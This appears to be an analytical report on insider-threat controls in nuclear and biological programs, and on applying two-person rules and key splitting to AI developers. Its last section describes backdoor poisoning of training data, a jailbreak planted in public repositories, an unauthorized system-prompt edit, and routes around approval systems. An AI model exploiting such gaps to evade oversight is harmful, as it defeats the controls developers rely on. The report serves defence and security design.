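In 2009 a federal judge authorised a review of Ivins's mental health and its lessons for preventing similar attacks. The reviewers, a group of mostly psychiatrists called the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, published their findings in *The Amerithrax Case* (2011). Ivins had a long psychiatric history, but he left it out of the medical forms he filled in each year. He gave background investigators some clues, which they did not follow up, according to CBS News' *Panel*. They could easily have checked his history, because he had signed several waivers of his medical privacy. *The Amerithrax Case*, as quoted by Good Morning America, described the disqualifying information as "readily available in the medical record".

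The forms were a weak rule because they relied on the person with the most to hide. The waivers failed because nobody used them. The panel believed that Ivins's history should have disqualified him, and it may well be right, but its members already knew that the FBI blamed him when they read his file. A screener reading the same file in 2000 would have had to distinguish him from the many people who see psychiatrists for years without harming anyone. That would have been hard, but the screener could at least have asked him about what was in the file.

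It isn't clear how quickly the institute acted once he was under suspicion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Army Issues New Regulations on “Biological Surety”* (2008) cites a Washington Post report that he kept his clearance and laboratory access until July 10, 2008, less than three weeks before his death. Other accounts say the army had restricted his access earlier.

The army revised its rules that summer. The new regulation, which took effect in October 2008, required interviews, record checks and medical evaluations for everyone with access to dangerous agents. It listed arrogance, inflexibility and suspiciousness among the traits that could bar someone from access. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research*, the institute's officials thought it was enough to find every item listed in their database, but the army also wanted them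 to match every item in the freezers to the database. The institute's method would reveal missing vials, but the army's was needed to find extra vials that somebody had grown and left unrecorded.

### Would a second person have stopped it?

After the FBI identified Ivins, the Pentagon asked its Defense Science Board to review security at its biological laboratories. In its report, *Department of Defense Biological Safety and Security Program* (2009), the board was sceptical of the two-person rule. It judged that an insider could probably remove a sample from a laboratory whatever the defences. A thief can see when their partner under the rule has turned away, and the rooms are too cramped for anyone to watch continuously.

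The board preferred video cameras because a thief can't tell when someone is watching, but it admitted that laboratories were not using them effectively. The guards who glanced at the screens were not experts in laboratory work, and most laboratories kept recordings for only 30 to 45 days. Investigators in the Ivins case took more than five years to settle on the flask, so recordings deleted after 45 days would have been useless to them. The board recommended longer storage and random checks by supervisors.

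These arguments apply well to theft but less well to what the government says Ivins did, which was to prepare the spores in the laboratory, with its equipment, over several evenings. The board itself thought a second person would be "very likely to detect" such preparation and would deter people from using government facilities for it. A partner would therefore probably have forced Ivins to work somewhere else. The board thought a determined person could do the work in a garage or basement. But Ivins, who examined the spores for the FBI before he became a suspect, said they were not "garage" spores and that whoever made them had used professional techniques. A home-made powder might have been less pure and perhaps less deadly.

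The board's conclusions deserve some caution because it completed its study in six weeks and relied on briefings and visits, with no direct way to observe how people worked. But its distinction is useful. A second person can interrupt long or conspicuous work much more easily than a theft that takes a few seconds.

### Nuclear warheads on the wrong flight

In 2007 the Air Force flew missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana without realising they carried nuclear warheads. Several crews had handled the missiles in turn, and their checks should have revealed the warheads.

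Nobody had to be drunk, ill or disloyal for this failure to happen, so a reliability program could have done little to prevent it. A second person may not help either if both people believe the missile is unarmed, because moving it then looks correct to both. Each later crew may also have trusted the crew before it. A shared mistaken belief can make any number of pairs fail together, so each crew should inspect the missile itself before learning what the previous crew concluded.

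### What auditors found at the Department of Energy

Audits show more of a program's routine operation than disasters do. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Management Controls over Selected Aspects of the Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program* (2009) examined two sites in detail, the Pantex Plant in Texas and the Nevada Test Site, and reviewed the written plans of nine others. The basic system worked, in that people who needed certification had it and the sites renewed it on time. The auditors found no specific case of an impaired person on duty.

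The same medicine could have different consequences at different sites. At Pantex, certain employees could take narcotic painkillers, sedating sleeping pills or anti-anxiety drugs if they then waited eight hours before work. The medical director in Nevada recommended that people stay off human reliability program duties until the drug had completely left the body. The Department of Energy's chief medical officer said that a single eight-hour limit had no scientific basis, because drugs leave the blood at different rates. After eight hours, about 6 percent of a dose remains if half disappears every two hours, but about 79 percent remains if half disappears every 24 hours.

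The problem was worse when someone worked temporarily at another site. The worker remained under the home site's policy, and the home site did not share medical information with the host site. A Pantex technician could therefore work in Nevada while taking a drug that the Nevada doctors would not have allowed, without those doctors knowing.

The sites also differed widely in how long people had to go without alcohol before work, though all of them enforced the breath limit of 0.02.

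| Site or office | Hours without alcohol before work |
|---|---|
| Office of Secure Transportation | 10 for nuclear explosive duties |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 8 for nuclear explosive duties, 4 for other HRP posts |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Savannah River, Richland and Idaho | No posts under the eight-hour rule |

The regulation allowed much of this variation. It applied the eight-hour rule only to people with nuclear explosive duties and anyone else a site designated, and it left decisions about medicines to each site's doctors. The auditors therefore faulted the rule more than the people applying it. They also noted that Pantex certified the managers who ran the program while Nevada did not. The National Nuclear Security Administration replied that leaving these managers uncertified posed no significant risk. The auditors' position seems safer, because an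 impaired manager who never touches a weapon could still approve the wrong person.

### Steroids at Oak Ridge

The same audit reported that the HRP had failed to detect the use of anabolic steroids, which can cause aggression, mood swings and depression, by guards at the department's Oak Ridge complex in Tennessee. The guards were certified under the program and held sensitive posts. Its drug tests did not check for steroids, and investigators learned of the steroid use from anonymous sources and other police work. The department took action against six guards. Some resigned, and others lost their jobs or their place in the program.

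In a 2006 inspection of the program at Livermore, the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General had already noted that the drug tests omitted commonly abused drugs such as narcotic painkillers and hallucinogens, and had recommended a review. The department commissioned a study, which concluded that testing for more drugs was unwarranted. Leaving the tests as they were may have been a reasonable use of money, since no laboratory can test for everything, but it made the program more dependent on people to report drug use. Some of the Oak Ridge guards claimed not to know that they had to report steroids, and apparently none of the colleagues who knew about the steroid use reported it to the program, unless the anonymous sources were among them.

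The Livermore inspection also found simpler lapses, in which the rules were adequate but the site did not follow them. The laboratory's method for choosing people for drug and alcohol tests did not ensure randomness. Some people called in unexpectedly did not have to say whether they had been drinking. Medical reviews were not always as thorough as the regulation required.

Less is known about recent problems. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General published the recommendations from its 2024 audit of the Savannah River Site in South Carolina but withheld the report itself. The office told officials to look for gaps in access controls or procedures that had led to "personnel accountability exceptions" in one part of the site, and to review the log of these exceptions every month. The phrase presumably means that the system's records did not accurately show who was inside. If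 so, officials had a log of problems but were not reading it often enough to see a trend, which resembles what happened with the access records at USAMRIID. Without the report, outsiders can't tell whether the exceptions were serious or mostly people forgetting to swipe a badge.

### Why the signs go unreported

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects cases of insider harm from nuclear sites, armies, banks and other organisations. In many of them, somebody saw a warning sign but found an innocent explanation for it or a reason to leave the matter to others.

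Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and could enter them without an escort, except for their most sensitive areas. He called non-Muslim colleagues infidels and told fellow union members that if a holy war came, they should "look out". The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of the union members reported him. In 2010 the authorities in Yemen arrested him over alleged links to al-Qaeda. He did no known harm at the plants, but his colleagues could not have known that in advance.

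Guards can explain away alarms as well as people's odd behaviour. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the defences of the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which stores enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of weapons. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras guards needed to check the cause had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the protesters hammering on the wall before dawn and assumed it was construction work. The protesters were outsiders, but the case is relevant to any program that relies on people to notice oddities, because people will eventually stop investigating alarms if nearly all of them are false.

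A group can also adopt a bad norm together. At the same complex, the department's inspectors found in 2004 that the company providing the guards had cheated on security exercises for years. Managers told guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the mock attackers would target, and some guards reportedly disabled the sensors that recorded when mock attackers shot them. The company received high scores and $2.2 million in bonuses. Certifying each guard separately would not have prevented this, because managers organised it and a guard who objected would have threatened everyone's bonus. Similarly, a soldier who wanted to report the marijuana ring that Abrams described would have had to report many of his friends.

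Records often don't follow a person from one post to the next. Before Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, he had spent years defending suicide bombers to colleagues and supervisors at an army hospital. His detailed files stayed at each post, and the army destroyed them when he moved. The evaluations that did follow him were all positive, partly because the army was short of officers of his rank and a bad review would have caused trouble for its writer. Soldiers say that a poor performer who gets good reviews so that another unit will take him has been "packaged for export". An official who later examined Hasan's emails to a suspected terrorist saw only the positive evaluations and decided that Hasan was doing research.

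Hasan was not in a nuclear post, and the PRP's commanders would have had more information and more power to act than his supervisors did. But they also write evaluations, need staff and transfer people to other units. Investigators did not ask for Ivins's psychiatric records, and sites did not share the medical files at Pantex, so the people who needed this information did not get it.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of sabotage through computer systems in which 97 percent of the insiders had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. The researchers studied only people who had attacked, so we can't tell from the figure how many harmless employees had also worried someone. Because attackers are so rare, worrying behaviour would justify a conversation with a supervisor but rarely a dismissal.

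### Two insiders at once

The two-person rule can fail when someone coerces both people, however honest and vigilant they are. The Northern Bank in Northern Ireland designed its vault so that only two managers together could open it. In 2004, thieves took the families of two managers hostage and forced both men to help them steal £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of being a willing participant, but a court acquitted him. The control worked as designed, and a reliability program would have been right to certify both men.

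Voluntary conspiracies are not rare either. In one database of crimes at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry, about one in ten involved several insiders. Bunn and a colleague surveyed nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, yet none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. The database covers mostly ordinary crime, where the rewards are easier to share and the penalties are lower, so one in ten is probably too high for nuclear theft. But one in ten is still well above the result of multiplying two small, independent probabilities.

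### Have the controls stopped anyone?

These cases can't show how often the programs fail, because successes don't make news. When a technician's partner stops him from connecting the wrong cable, there is no accident to report, and a commander who removes a troubled airman never learns what the airman would have done.

Public examples of success are scarce, and most are ambiguous. In 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. The authorities foiled the plot. The Russian security service claimed the credit, and Bunn and Sagan do not suggest that a second person or a screening program uncovered it. The commercial anthrax laboratory had no known theft, but perhaps nobody there wanted to steal anything. Its working arrangements certainly made it easier to establish that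 its staff were innocent, which benefits the people under such a rule as well as their employer.

There is better evidence that the programs catch impairment. In the NRC's figures, each positive result from a test that managers ordered on suspicion records a case where somebody noticed a problem and acted on it. Double-checking also helped nurses find planted errors in the simulated-patient trial. Neither result shows that a program has prevented nuclear theft or sabotage.

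Better evidence probably exists in files that nobody has compiled. The 2009 audit found that the Department of Energy had no performance measures for running the HRP. Nuclear safety engineers routinely share reports of accidents and near misses through international bodies, but Bunn and Sagan found nothing comparable in nuclear security. Air Force teams already have to report wrong steps to a supervisor, however, so the Air Force could count how often a second person has prevented a mistake and publish the total without revealing anything about the weapons.

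## What do the programs cost the people and organisations under them?

Nobody has counted what the programs prevent, and there is little public information about what they cost. The Department of Energy does not seem to publish a total for the HRP, but it does estimate the cost of the paperwork, because federal agencies have to report how much time their forms take. Its *Supporting Statement for the Human Reliability Program* estimates that contractors' employees spend 4,610 hours a year on the program's forms, at a cost of $405,680. About 8,900 of them go through certification each year, so this is roughly half an hour and $46 per person. The estimate leaves out federal employees, who make up 5 to 10 percent of participants. It also leaves out medical examinations, most staff time and lost work, which probably cost far more than the forms.

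Even the paperwork estimates are unstable. The Department of Energy's *Agency Information Collection Renewal* (2022) gave 3,587 hours and $315,656 for the same number of forms. The whole difference comes from allowing ten minutes instead of six for the form for each of 15,343 alcohol tests. The department's *Human Reliabilty Program Burden Hours Report* appears to contain an arithmetic error. It lists 10,340 certifications at six minutes each, which should take 1,034 hours, but gives 6,204, as if six minutes were 0.6 hours. In a 2013 filing, the department cut its estimate for all the forms by 27,148 hours, to 3,873, and attributed the change to experience of running the program.

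### A worked example for one plant

These figures are illustrative, except for the hourly labour cost of $88, which comes from the department's paperwork estimate. Suppose a plant has 1,000 certified workers, who each spend one working day a year on examinations, tests, instruction and forms, and eight full-time staff who run the program. Suppose also that the plant temporarily removes 3 percent of the certified workers each year, about the rate at which the PRP permanently removed people in 1990. Each removed worker spends six months on full pay without doing any useful work.

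| Cost | Assumption | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' time | 8 hours each at $88 an hour | $0.7 million |
| Program staff | 8 people at $200,000 each, including benefits and overheads | $1.6 million |
| Pay during temporary removals | 30 people for six months each | $2.7 million |
| Total | | $5.0 million |

The program costs about $5,000 per certified worker, around a hundred times the paperwork figure. More than half of that is pay for people awaiting a decision. If decisions took two years instead of six months, this pay alone would rise to $11 million. The plant could reduce this cost by giving removed workers other jobs, though a guard or a plutonium technician may have few skills that the rest of the site needs.

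The two-person rule also adds the cost of a second worker's time. If the plant had 20 workstations where one person could do the job alone, each in use for 2,000 hours a year, a second worker at every station would cost $3.5 million a year. The net cost would be lower if the second worker also helped with the task, for instance by reading out the procedure.

### Years on paid leave

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Procurement Administration and Human Reliability Program Revocations* (2016) examined a complaint from the Office of Secure Transportation, whose armed federal agents escort nuclear weapons by road. Inspectors confirmed the complaint that the department had no deadline for reinstating agents or revoking their certification after a temporary removal. Agents stayed on paid administrative leave until a final decision, which could take years.

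At the time, Part 712 limited a few late stages of an appeal to 30 days but set no time limit for most of the process. A nuclear security official told the inspectors that one of the longest waits came between the temporary removal and the first decision to revoke. An agent whose clearance was also in question might have to wait for that case to finish too. The Office of Secure Transportation's own plan gave no timetable, on the grounds that incidents varied too much. That is a reasonable objection to a single fixed deadline, but the office could still have set a target and required a written explanation for missing it.

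Department of Energy officials said they had been trying to rewrite Part 712 since about 2007, partly to address the delays. In 2011 the department began changing its internal policies in response to findings by the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles disclosures from federal whistleblowers. An outside assessment in 2013 also criticised the delays. The department issued procedures in 2012 and 2014, and the 2014 procedures set time goals for two headquarters offices that handled appeals. The department's Office of Inspector General recommended specific time limits wherever possible, and the department agreed.

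The Department of Energy's 2018 revision did not add most of the missing deadlines. It set one for telling workers about a temporary removal but none for ending the removal, although that was the main complaint. The revision also removed a deadline. The Under Secretary previously had 30 days to issue a final decision, according to the 2016 inspection, but the current wording in *Final decision by DOE Under Secretary* sets no limit.

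Paid leave protects workers' income while they wait. It also weakens the employer's incentive to hurry if the government reimburses the cost, as it does for most contractors at the weapons plants. A worker who spends two years at home may still lose skills and promotions, and colleagues may assume he did something wrong.

### Can a duty to report treatment discourage it?

Workers must tell the medical staff about any condition that needs treatment, even if it does not affect their work. A technician who takes a low dose of an antidepressant and works well must therefore report it. If she never sees a doctor, she must still report anything that might affect her work, but she can more easily persuade herself that there is nothing to report. Similarly, the medical check after five days of sick leave gives someone who wants to avoid questions a reason to come back after four.

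The Department of Energy does not treat seeking care as the end of a career. Workers can ask for a medical evaluation themselves, doctors can recommend restricting a worker's duties instead of removing the worker, and people can return after treatment. The Air Force also stopped assuming, in its 2014 reforms, that an outside medical appointment made an airman unfit. But a worker deciding whether to see a psychologist will probably think about the last colleague who did, and if that colleague spent a year off duty, a regulation will do little to reassure them.

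A duty to report can make a workforce less safe even if every report leads to good care. Suppose that 100 certified workers have depression, and that 50 would seek treatment if they didn't have to report it. Suppose also that the yearly chance of a serious lapse at work is 4 percent for an untreated worker, 2 percent for one in treatment, and 1 percent for one in treatment whom the program's doctors also monitor. Without the duty, the employer can expect three lapses a year. With the duty, it can expect 2.5 if all 50 still seek treatment and are monitored. But if 20 of the 50 avoid treatment, 70 workers go untreated, and the expected number rises to 3.1. In this example, the duty increases lapses if it deters more than a third of the 50.

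The real numbers may be very different. The most important one is the share of workers who avoid treatment because of the program. An employer could estimate it with an anonymous survey run by someone outside the program. Individual cases are a poor substitute for a survey because a person's motives can be unclear. Bruce Ivins, for example, left his psychiatric history off his yearly medical forms, but we don't know whether he did so to keep his post.

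The size of the effect probably also depends on the condition. A worker can't hide a broken wrist and loses little by reporting it. Depression, anxiety and heavy drinking are easier to hide and carry more stigma, and they are among the conditions most important for the program to detect.

### What inspectors found when workers complained

Workers and officials have also complained that managers ran the HRP unfairly or carelessly. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Management of Certain Aspects of the Human Reliability Program and Incident Reporting* (2015) examined allegations that someone had sabotaged the program at the Office of Secure Transportation, and that officials had mishandled it and covered up a security violation. The inspectors substantiated parts of the mishandling allegation, but not the sabotage or the cover-up.

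The violation took place in July 2011, when an agent who was under temporary removal and not qualified to carry weapons insisted on joining a mission to another agency's nuclear weapons facility. An official asked a superior to stop him. The superior let the agent go, and later said he had ordered him to keep to duties that did not include entering the facility. The agent entered anyway and signed a receipt for the material. Officials said that he never physically possessed the material or had unescorted access to the storage area.

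The operations centre that sent the other agency information about the agents on a mission did not know who was under temporary removal. The office therefore had the burden of removing the agent without the protection that removal was meant to give. It also began its inquiry five days after a control centre reportedly learned of the incident, although the department's rules allowed 24 hours to establish the facts. The inspectors heard conflicting accounts of who had reported what and could not resolve them.

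A later complaint came from guards employed by the contractor National Strategic Protective Services at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegations of Mismanagement of the Human Reliability Program* (2017) considered three claims.

| Claim | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Managers did not give timely written notice of removals | Substantiated, but the rule then in force did not require notice of a temporary removal |
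| Managers disciplined people unequally | Not substantiated, because the inspectors found no clear trend |
| Managers ordered drug tests without cause | Not substantiated, because they found documents or testimony supporting the tests |

The notice requirement in the 2018 revision closed the gap that had led to the complaint about notice. The claim about discipline was much harder to test. One concern was that workers were punished more harshly when their union became involved, but nobody knew what the punishments would otherwise have been. None of the organisations running the program kept a complete list of removals, and individual files did not always record each removal or the detailed reasons for it, so a real pattern of unfair treatment might have gone undetected.

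The inspectors also found that two people kept performing HRP duties for up to six days after an official decided to remove them, because the signed letter took that long to reach the contractor responsible for restricting access. The official's office then began delivering these letters by hand. Better records would therefore help workers challenge removals and managers enforce them.

### Privacy, disability and drug tests

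The releases that HRP workers sign count as consent only because the workers could choose another job. An experienced weapons technician has little choice, because few other employers need those skills.

Federal agencies must explain why their forms ask about private matters. The Department of Energy replied that the information on its HRP forms does not include "anything of a sensitive nature". This is partly true, since most of the forms contain little more than signatures and dates, but some record alcohol test results and another authorises the release of program records. The department received no public comments on its 2022 paperwork notice, perhaps because workers found the forms a small burden or because few of them knew about the notice.

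The program has become less intrusive in some ways. The Department of Energy's *10 CFR Part 712 Human Reliability Program* (2009) required everyone in the program to submit part of a national security questionnaire each year and to pass a counterintelligence evaluation that included a polygraph. The 2018 list of general requirements omits the yearly questionnaire and limits the counterintelligence evaluation to designated posts. This probably did little to weaken security, because polygraphs perform poorly in screening.

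The Department of Energy resolves any doubt about eligibility against the worker, which could exclude people with disabilities who would have worked safely for decades. Doctors must look for conditions such as impaired hearing, heart disease and hormonal disorders, including diabetes, but most people with such conditions can do most jobs safely. The doctors must receive a job task analysis and consider the duties of the particular post, which gives workers some protection. However, they often can't be certain how a chronic illness will develop. People with unusual conditions are probably most at risk of exclusion because doctors have less evidence about them.

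The dispute about drug testing at Oak Ridge involved few tests. The guard contractor's employees subject to testing took 503 drug tests in 2014 and 2015, and managers requested 36 of them. Most of the 36 followed events such as vehicle accidents and workplace injury claims. Only three were "for cause", meaning that someone's behaviour or condition had raised suspicion. Managers explained all three to the inspectors orally but had documents for only one. Testing people after an injury claim has a safety purpose, but it may also discourage them from reporting minor injuries.

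### Could a manager use removal against a critic?

The features that let a supervisor act quickly on a real danger could also help a hostile supervisor sideline someone. The Department of Energy's list of warning signs includes hostility towards authority and failure to comply with work directives. These signs could describe a technician who arrives drunk and swears at his supervisor, but also a highly reliable engineer who angrily refuses an instruction to skip a safety check.

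If the department revoked her certification, she could ask for a hearing, and an administrative judge could compel witnesses to attend. But Part 712 gives her no right to a hearing over a temporary removal. A manager who wanted to silence her could therefore avoid a hearing by keeping her on temporary removal and never reaching a final decision.

She would have other options. At Oak Ridge, guards could file a formal grievance or complain to the contractor's federal overseers or the department's headquarters. Managers said that guards had used these routes, but the inspectors also heard that people were not fully using them. Some people may have been unaware of the routes, doubted they would help, or feared the consequences of complaining.

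The inspections did not show that managers had used the HRP against critics. An earlier review of the Office of Secure Transportation, in 2010, also did not substantiate claims that the program was unfair or inconsistent. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but inspectors who rely on incomplete files and the testimony of the accused managers would miss many cases of retaliation. Two changes would reduce the risk with little effect on security, because supervisors could still remove a dangerous person immediately. The department could require someone outside the site to review any temporary removal that lasts more than, say, 90 days. It could also record the date of and reasons for every removal, so that auditors could check whether people who had recently raised concerns were more likely to lose their duties.

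### Paying by the act or by the person

The cost of a two-person rule grows with the number of acts it covers and the time each takes, while the cost of a reliability program grows mainly with the number of people in it. At the invented plant, certifying one more worker costs about $5,000 a year, which would pay for 57 hours of a colleague's time at $88 an hour. Escorting an electrician who needs to enter a sensitive area for 20 hours a year would cost much less, at $1,760, and would let him keep his medical history private. Certification would be cheaper for someone who works there every day.

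The savings are larger when an organisation can remove the need for either control. If a plant redesigns a task so that nobody can do serious harm alone, it no longer needs a second worker for that task, and the people who do nothing else sensitive can leave the program. Both departments tell managers not to add posts unnecessarily. Designating fewer posts also means that fewer people have to disclose an illness or risk a long removal.

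An organisation can certify too few people. Four certified workers can form six pairs, but if one is removed, the remaining three can form only three. With ten workers, losing one reduces the number of pairs from 45 to 36. Each removal is therefore more disruptive in a very small group, which puts pressure on managers to keep a worker they have doubts about. The same people also work together repeatedly, so an insider can more easily predict who their partner will be. It is usually safer to cut the number of critical actions first, and then certify enough people to cover the remaining ones when someone is ill, on holiday or under review.

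## Which actions at an AI developer could require two people?

An AI developer that wanted to use the two-person rule would first have to decide which actions are critical. If it required a second approval for everything, its engineers would soon approve requests without reading them, much as nurses confirm a dose that a colleague has already worked out. The developer could judge each action by how much harm it could do, whether the company could undo it, how often people need to do it, and whether software can block it until a second person agrees.

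The last of these matters because watching an engineer work reveals so little. A technician in a warhead plant can watch her partner's hands, but an engineer copying a secret file looks the same as one answering email. However, almost everything an engineer does goes through a computer system, which can block a command that only one person has approved.

### The candidates

Copying the model weights is the closest match to stealing nuclear material. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, estimates that this would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The developer can't recall the copy and may not notice the theft. Employees rarely need to make a complete copy, except for jobs such as setting up a new data centre, so requiring a second person's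 approval would take little time.

Tampering with training is harder to control. An employee could make a model perform worse, or plant a backdoor, which makes it misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. No reviewer could find 250 documents by reading an entire training set. Changes to the training objective, the score that training pushes the model to raise, are easier to review because the code involved is usually limited.

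A second person also can't stop an attacker who never asks for anything. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, which the developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users get round the model's safety restrictions, and nobody at DeepSeek had to request anything unusual. Filters for poisoned data and records of where data came from, both of which Banerjee and Aarne recommend, are better suited to this problem.

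Many of a deployed model's safeguards are separate programs, called classifiers, that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. An employee could switch them off and on again within minutes, but nobody could take back what the model told people in between. Switching off either the classifiers or the logs should require two people, because someone who can switch off the logs alone can hide their other actions.

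A recent failure at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests that requiring approval to switch off safeguards would not be enough. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the company disclosed the problem in a safety report in August 2026. A commentary on that report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that what is apparently the same gap lasted eleven months before the company noticed. If the filters were never on, nobody would have needed approval to switch them off. A developer should therefore require approval to run a model without its filters, and have software check continually that they are working.

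A company also gives its deployed model written instructions, often called a system prompt, that come before the user's message. An edit to them affects every user at once, though the company can reverse it in minutes. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about other things. Its developer, xAI, said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and had got round its review process. The company promised new measures to stop employees from changing the instructions without review. Users noticed quickly because the replies were so odd, and a subtler change might have lasted much longer.

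Releasing a model usually takes many people and weeks of planning, so a lone engineer is less of a concern than a leader who overrules everyone else. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can keep them, and guarding the company's own copies no longer has any point.

The table gives rough judgements for a large developer.

| Action | Possible harm | Can the company undo it? | How often people need to do it | Can software enforce consent? |
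|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying all the weights | Very large | No | Rarely | Yes, if every existing copy is in a controlled system |
| Changing the training objective or code | Large and perhaps hidden | By retraining, if somebody finds the change | Daily | Yes, but the reviewer has to understand the change |
| Adding training data | Large and perhaps hidden | By retraining, if somebody finds the bad data | Often | For the choice of sources, but hardly for their contents |
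| Switching off safeguards or logs | Large | The setting, but not what happened meanwhile | Rarely | Yes |
| Editing a deployed model's instructions | Moderate to large | Yes, within minutes | Often | Yes |
| Releasing a model on the company's servers | Large | Mostly | A few times a year | Yes, for the final technical step |
| Publishing the weights | Very large if the model is dangerous | No | Rarely | Yes, in the same way as copying |
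| Changing the approval system | As large as for the worst action it controls | Partly | Occasionally | Only if nobody can administer it alone |

Copying weights, switching off safeguards and changing the approval system are the strongest candidates for a two-person rule, because they are dangerous, rare and possible to block. Applying the rule to frequent actions would take more staff time. If engineers made 200 changes to training code a day and each took 15 minutes to review properly, the reviews would take 50 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than six people. The company could reserve the most careful review for changes to the objective and to the parts of the code that affect safety.

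Actions that reduce danger should need only one person. An engineer who sees a model doing harm should be able to shut it down immediately, since a mistaken shutdown costs some revenue and annoys customers, while waiting for a second person could be much worse.

### How a request would work

With multi-party authorization, the software requires a second person's consent before it carries out an action. Suppose an engineer needs to copy a model's weights to a new data centre. She has no standing permission, so she submits a request that names the model, the destination and the reason.

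Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended this arrangement for all systems that companies use to develop, train, host and deploy the most advanced models. Nobody would have permanent access to critical systems, and anyone who needed access would ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic argued that even young AI companies without large resources could do this.

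A second employee then has to approve the request. Ideally, the system chooses this person from a group who understand the work, so that the engineer can't pick a friend or someone who reports to her. To avoid the primed checks common in hospitals, the approver should look up whether the company is really opening a data centre at that address before reading her explanation. Both employees should also have to use a physical security key, because software can only recognise accounts and a thief with two stolen passwords could otherwise pass for two people.

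The permission covers this one copy and expires after a few hours, so someone who takes over the engineer's laptop a week later can't use that permission.

The system records the request, the approval and the copying in a log that reveals tampering. The log can store a short code, called a hash, with each entry. A computer calculates each hash from that entry and the previous entry's hash. If an insider alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the ones after it. He could recalculate all the later hashes too, so the company should regularly save the latest one somewhere he can't reach. Somebody also has to read the log, which apparently nobody did in time at the army's anthrax laboratory.

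Finally, the company needs a rule for emergencies. If a service fails at three in the morning and no approver answers, one engineer may have to go ahead alone. The system can allow this, alert the security team immediately and require a review the next day. But the exception should cover only urgent repairs, not actions like copying weights, which can nearly always wait until morning.

An override is also the obvious way to get around the rule. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass approval for security-related code by using a "force submit" button, opening the files directly or exploiting a known flaw. For the most sensitive systems, it rejects any recovery route. If a key to the weights is lost, the data are lost forever, and if the system breaks down, it stays down until staff can repair it without breaking a security rule. Few companies would accept this for a product that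 customers use all day.

### Administrators and code reviewers

The people who maintain a computer system often have more power over it than its users do. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contract systems administrator at the US National Security Agency, copied a large number of classified files and gave many of them to journalists. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that it was working on a two-person rule for its systems administrators. He later said that the agency also planned to cut their number by about 90 percent, mainly through automation.

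An AI developer has the same problem. An administrator who can edit the approval system might add himself to the list of approvers, or create a second account and approve his own request. Changes to the system therefore need at least as much protection as the actions it controls. Reducing the number of administrators is probably the more dependable of the agency's two measures, because it works even if the remaining administrators check each other carelessly.

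Software companies have much more everyday experience with code review, in which a second engineer must approve a change before it enters the company's shared code. Anthropic stated in 2023 that major technology companies already used multi-party review widely to protect against both skilled attackers and insiders. This is good evidence that large companies can manage the extra work, but weaker evidence of how many malicious changes reviewers catch, since a skilled insider can disguise a flaw as an ordinary mistake.

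An attacker can also get harmful code past an honest person. RAND gives the example of a malicious backdoor, discovered in 2024 in a widely used Linux utility, that the maintainer of an open-source project had unknowingly incorporated. A reviewer in a hurry could also approve harmful code without knowing, particularly if a trusted colleague wrote it.

### Splitting a key between three people

Approval software depends on the people who run it, but a company can also divide a secret so that no one has all of it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method in 1979 that lets any two of three people recover the secret, while one person alone learns nothing about it.

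The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose that the secret is 7. The company picks a random slope, here 4, and uses the line 7 + 4*x*. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The three people receive the points at *x* = 1, 2 and 3:

- 7 + 4 = 11, which leaves 0, so the first share is (1, 0);
- 7 + 8 = 15, which leaves 4, so the second share is (2, 4);
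- 7 + 12 = 19, which leaves 8, so the third share is (3, 8).

Suppose the second and third people combine their shares. The line rises from 4 to 8 in one step, so its slope is 4. Going back two steps from (2, 4) gives 4 − 8 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. If the first and third people combine theirs instead, the line rises by 8 over two steps, so the slope is still 4, and going back one step from (1, 0) gives 0 − 4 = −4, which is again 7.

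On her own, the second person knows only that the line passes through (2, 4). If the secret were 0, the slope would be 2. If it were 1, the slope would be 7, because 1 + 14 = 15, which also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11. Exactly one slope fits each of the 11 possible secrets, so her share doesn't make any of them more likely. A real system works the same way, but the secret is a far larger number that serves as the key to decrypt the weights.

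Splitting the key into shares is stronger than approval software in one respect, because an administrator cannot bypass the need for two shares. The company can also lose one share without losing the key. But the protection ends when two people combine their shares, because the computer they use then has the key and decrypts the weights. Someone who controls that computer can copy the key or the weights.

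A deployed model runs all day on many machines, and a training run constantly changes the weights, so the company can't gather two people each time a machine needs the key. Splitting the key is more useful for backups and for old models that nobody is running.

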